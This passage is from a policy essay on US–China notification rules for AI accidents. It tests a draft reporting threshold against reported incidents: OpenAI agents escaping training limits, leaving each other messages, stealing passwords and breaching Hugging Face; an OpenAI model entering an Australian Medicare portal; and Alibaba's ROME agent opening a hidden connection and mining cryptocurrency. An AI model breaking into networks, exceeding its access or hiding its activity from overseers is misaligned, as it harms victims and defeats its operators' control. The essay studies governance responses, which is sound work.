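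On paper, Beijing could hear about a serious incident at a Chinese company on the same day, while Washington might wait two weeks or never hear. But the Chinese rules cover harm to networks and data that affects the Chinese state, society or economy, so they may not apply to a Chinese model that damaged only a foreign bank. A company might also break the rules to protect itself. Even with fast domestic reporting, the Chinese government might not know about the accidents that matter most to Washington.

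### The breach of Hugging Face

The July attack is the best available test of these rules because both companies published what they knew and the dates are public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the events inside OpenAI, based on a talk the company gave in August, and Fortune (2026) gives the dates of the attack.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
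|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents gain indirect access to the internet during training | No sign that OpenAI had noticed |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage on an internal server; OpenAI repairs it and deletes messages they had left there | OpenAI knew about part of the problem |
| 9 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | Nobody |
| 13 July | The attack ends | Hugging Face, which had detected an intruder |
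| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its account | Everyone knew of an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies a second break-in on its own server and investigates | OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords, and learns that they were used in the attack | OpenAI knew that it was responsible |
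| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its account | Everyone |

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but could not name a suspect. It found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence that the attacker had altered its public models. OpenAI (2026) later found that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. According to Tom's Hardware, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, and its chief science officer said the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a human thief could sell.

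The breach did not trigger California's law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, but nobody died or was injured. OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web.

A lower threshold alone would not have produced a timely warning. If the breach had qualified, the 15 days would have started when OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, so a report could legally have reached California officials as late as 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended. Under China's four-hour deadline, officials would have heard on 20 July. That is much sooner, but still 11 days after the attack began, because neither deadline would have started until OpenAI discovered the breach.

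The reporting deadline starts earlier for the victim. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company with a reportable loss, the same four-hour rule would have required it to tell Chinese officials around 11 July, nine days before OpenAI knew anything. The report would have described an unknown AI agent that was stealing passwords and moving quickly between computers. Beijing might well have called Washington, which could have truthfully said that it knew of no such American system and would have had to correct that nine days later.

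An inquiry from Beijing could still have helped if US officials had passed the description to the main AI companies and asked each to check its records. The events of July suggest that such a check might take days, which is slow in a crisis but better than nothing. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day the public description appeared, and took another four days to recognize its own models.

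A warning could have come before the attack only on 4 July. OpenAI could see then that its agents had been leaving each other messages on a server they were supposed to use only for installing software, and that someone or something had misused a powerful password. It treated this as an internal security problem and reported the flaw to the server's supplier. Hardly any reporting threshold agreed between governments would have covered that day's outage, because a rule strict enough to catch it would also catch a great many ordinary faults at every AI company in both countries.

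Hugging Face's chief executive said on 21 July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A foreign ministry would probably have been slower to accept this.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted part of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable".

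The damage seems to have been small. The model had been researching the cost of Australian health care, and most of the site is open to anyone. OpenAI says the model reached summary statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that investigators were still examining that claim in late September. Both sides say there is no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that three other Australian government systems might also have been affected.

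The 84 days are counted from the intrusion, but reporting deadlines normally run from the day a company discovers an incident. OpenAI was still finding unauthorized logins by its models in late July, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face breach. If it found the Medicare case the same way, much of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. A company that runs thousands of agents may have to search its records regularly to learn what they have done.

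The Australian government did not tell the public until 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI told Services Australia. Emails and texts from that period show delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). So news of an incident can also be delayed after it reaches a government, while officials decide how serious it is and who else to tell.

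### A draft threshold, tried on real cases

Officials could start with a rule like this one, which combines Sheehan's concern about borders with the 1971 demand for immediate notice. A government would send an urgent message within four hours of learning that an AI system built or run in its country was acting without permission, and that one of two further things was true:

- the system had entered important computer networks in the other country, or was trying to
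- the system was running outside its operator's control and nobody had yet managed to stop it.

The test should also include a Chinese case. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper published at the end of 2025 by a team linked to Alibaba, describes an accident during the training of an AI agent called ROME. The company's firewall raised an alarm because the agent, without instructions, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The agent had also used some of the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The team found the cause and tightened its controls.

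| Case | Who was harmed | Who knew, and when | Would a US–China notice have been due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An American company and four accounts on other services | Hugging Face during the attack; OpenAI a week after it ended | Yes, from 9 to 13 July, but the US government could not have sent one because OpenAI did not know |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An Australian government agency, slightly | OpenAI by 10 September at the latest; Services Australia on that day | No, because the harm was in Australia and the intrusion was long over |
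| Alibaba's ROME agent, 2025 | Alibaba, which lost computing time | Alibaba, after its firewall raised an alarm | Probably not, because the company stopped the agent itself |

The draft rule would not have produced any urgent messages. It would also not cover the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in the spring, in which no AI system escaped or entered anyone's network.

That result is partly reassuring, since none of these accidents brought the two countries near a conflict, and a line that isn't used for minor accidents will be easier to take seriously. But if no messages are sent, the operators get no practice and the governments have no record of cases. The lack of messages would also hide the rule's dependence on someone tracing an attack to its source. In July an American AI attacked an outside company for four days, and the rule failed only because nobody had made that connection.

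Two additions would deal with much of this. One is a right to ask, taken from the 1971 agreement. A government that sees an unidentified AI in its networks could send the other a description and expect it to check with its companies within a day. The other is a slower, written report for accidents that are already over, which each government could send within, say, two weeks of learning that an AI system had broken into somebody else's network. A report on the Hugging Face case would mostly have repeated what OpenAI had published, so that case is a good first subject for Chan's selective sharing.

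Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, that because a notice comes only after an accident, the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. The July case suggests that waiting until release would be too late for some of these duties, because the most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

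### When the harmed country is a third one

Neither the urgent message nor the written report would necessarily have helped Australia, which is not a party to the channel. The draft rule applies when an American system has harmed China or a Chinese system has harmed the United States, but most of the world's networks are in neither country.

The written report could make things worse. If Washington had sent Beijing a note about the Medicare case as soon as OpenAI discovered it, China's government might have learned about a security hole in an Australian government website before Australia did. That would be an absurd way to treat an ally, and dangerous if the hole was still open. Any duty to report accidents in other countries would need to require telling the affected country first.

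The 1986 convention avoids the problem by requiring a government to notify every country that the harm affects or may affect. The government can do this through a UN agency that passes the news on. No equivalent agency exists for AI. Until one does, Washington and Beijing could each promise to warn any affected government directly, which would need no new institution and require little of them. This would also meet part of Yuyuan Tantian's request that more countries have a voice in AI governance.

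The two governments have a selfish reason to make that promise. Suppose that in June an unidentified agent had damaged Australian hospitals instead of reading statistics. Australia is an American ally and has publicly accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into its networks before. Its investigators might have blamed China and asked Washington for support before the American company that owned the agent knew what its model had done. Such a false accusation could draw the United States and China into a confrontation, even though neither had been attacked or had any reason to call the other.
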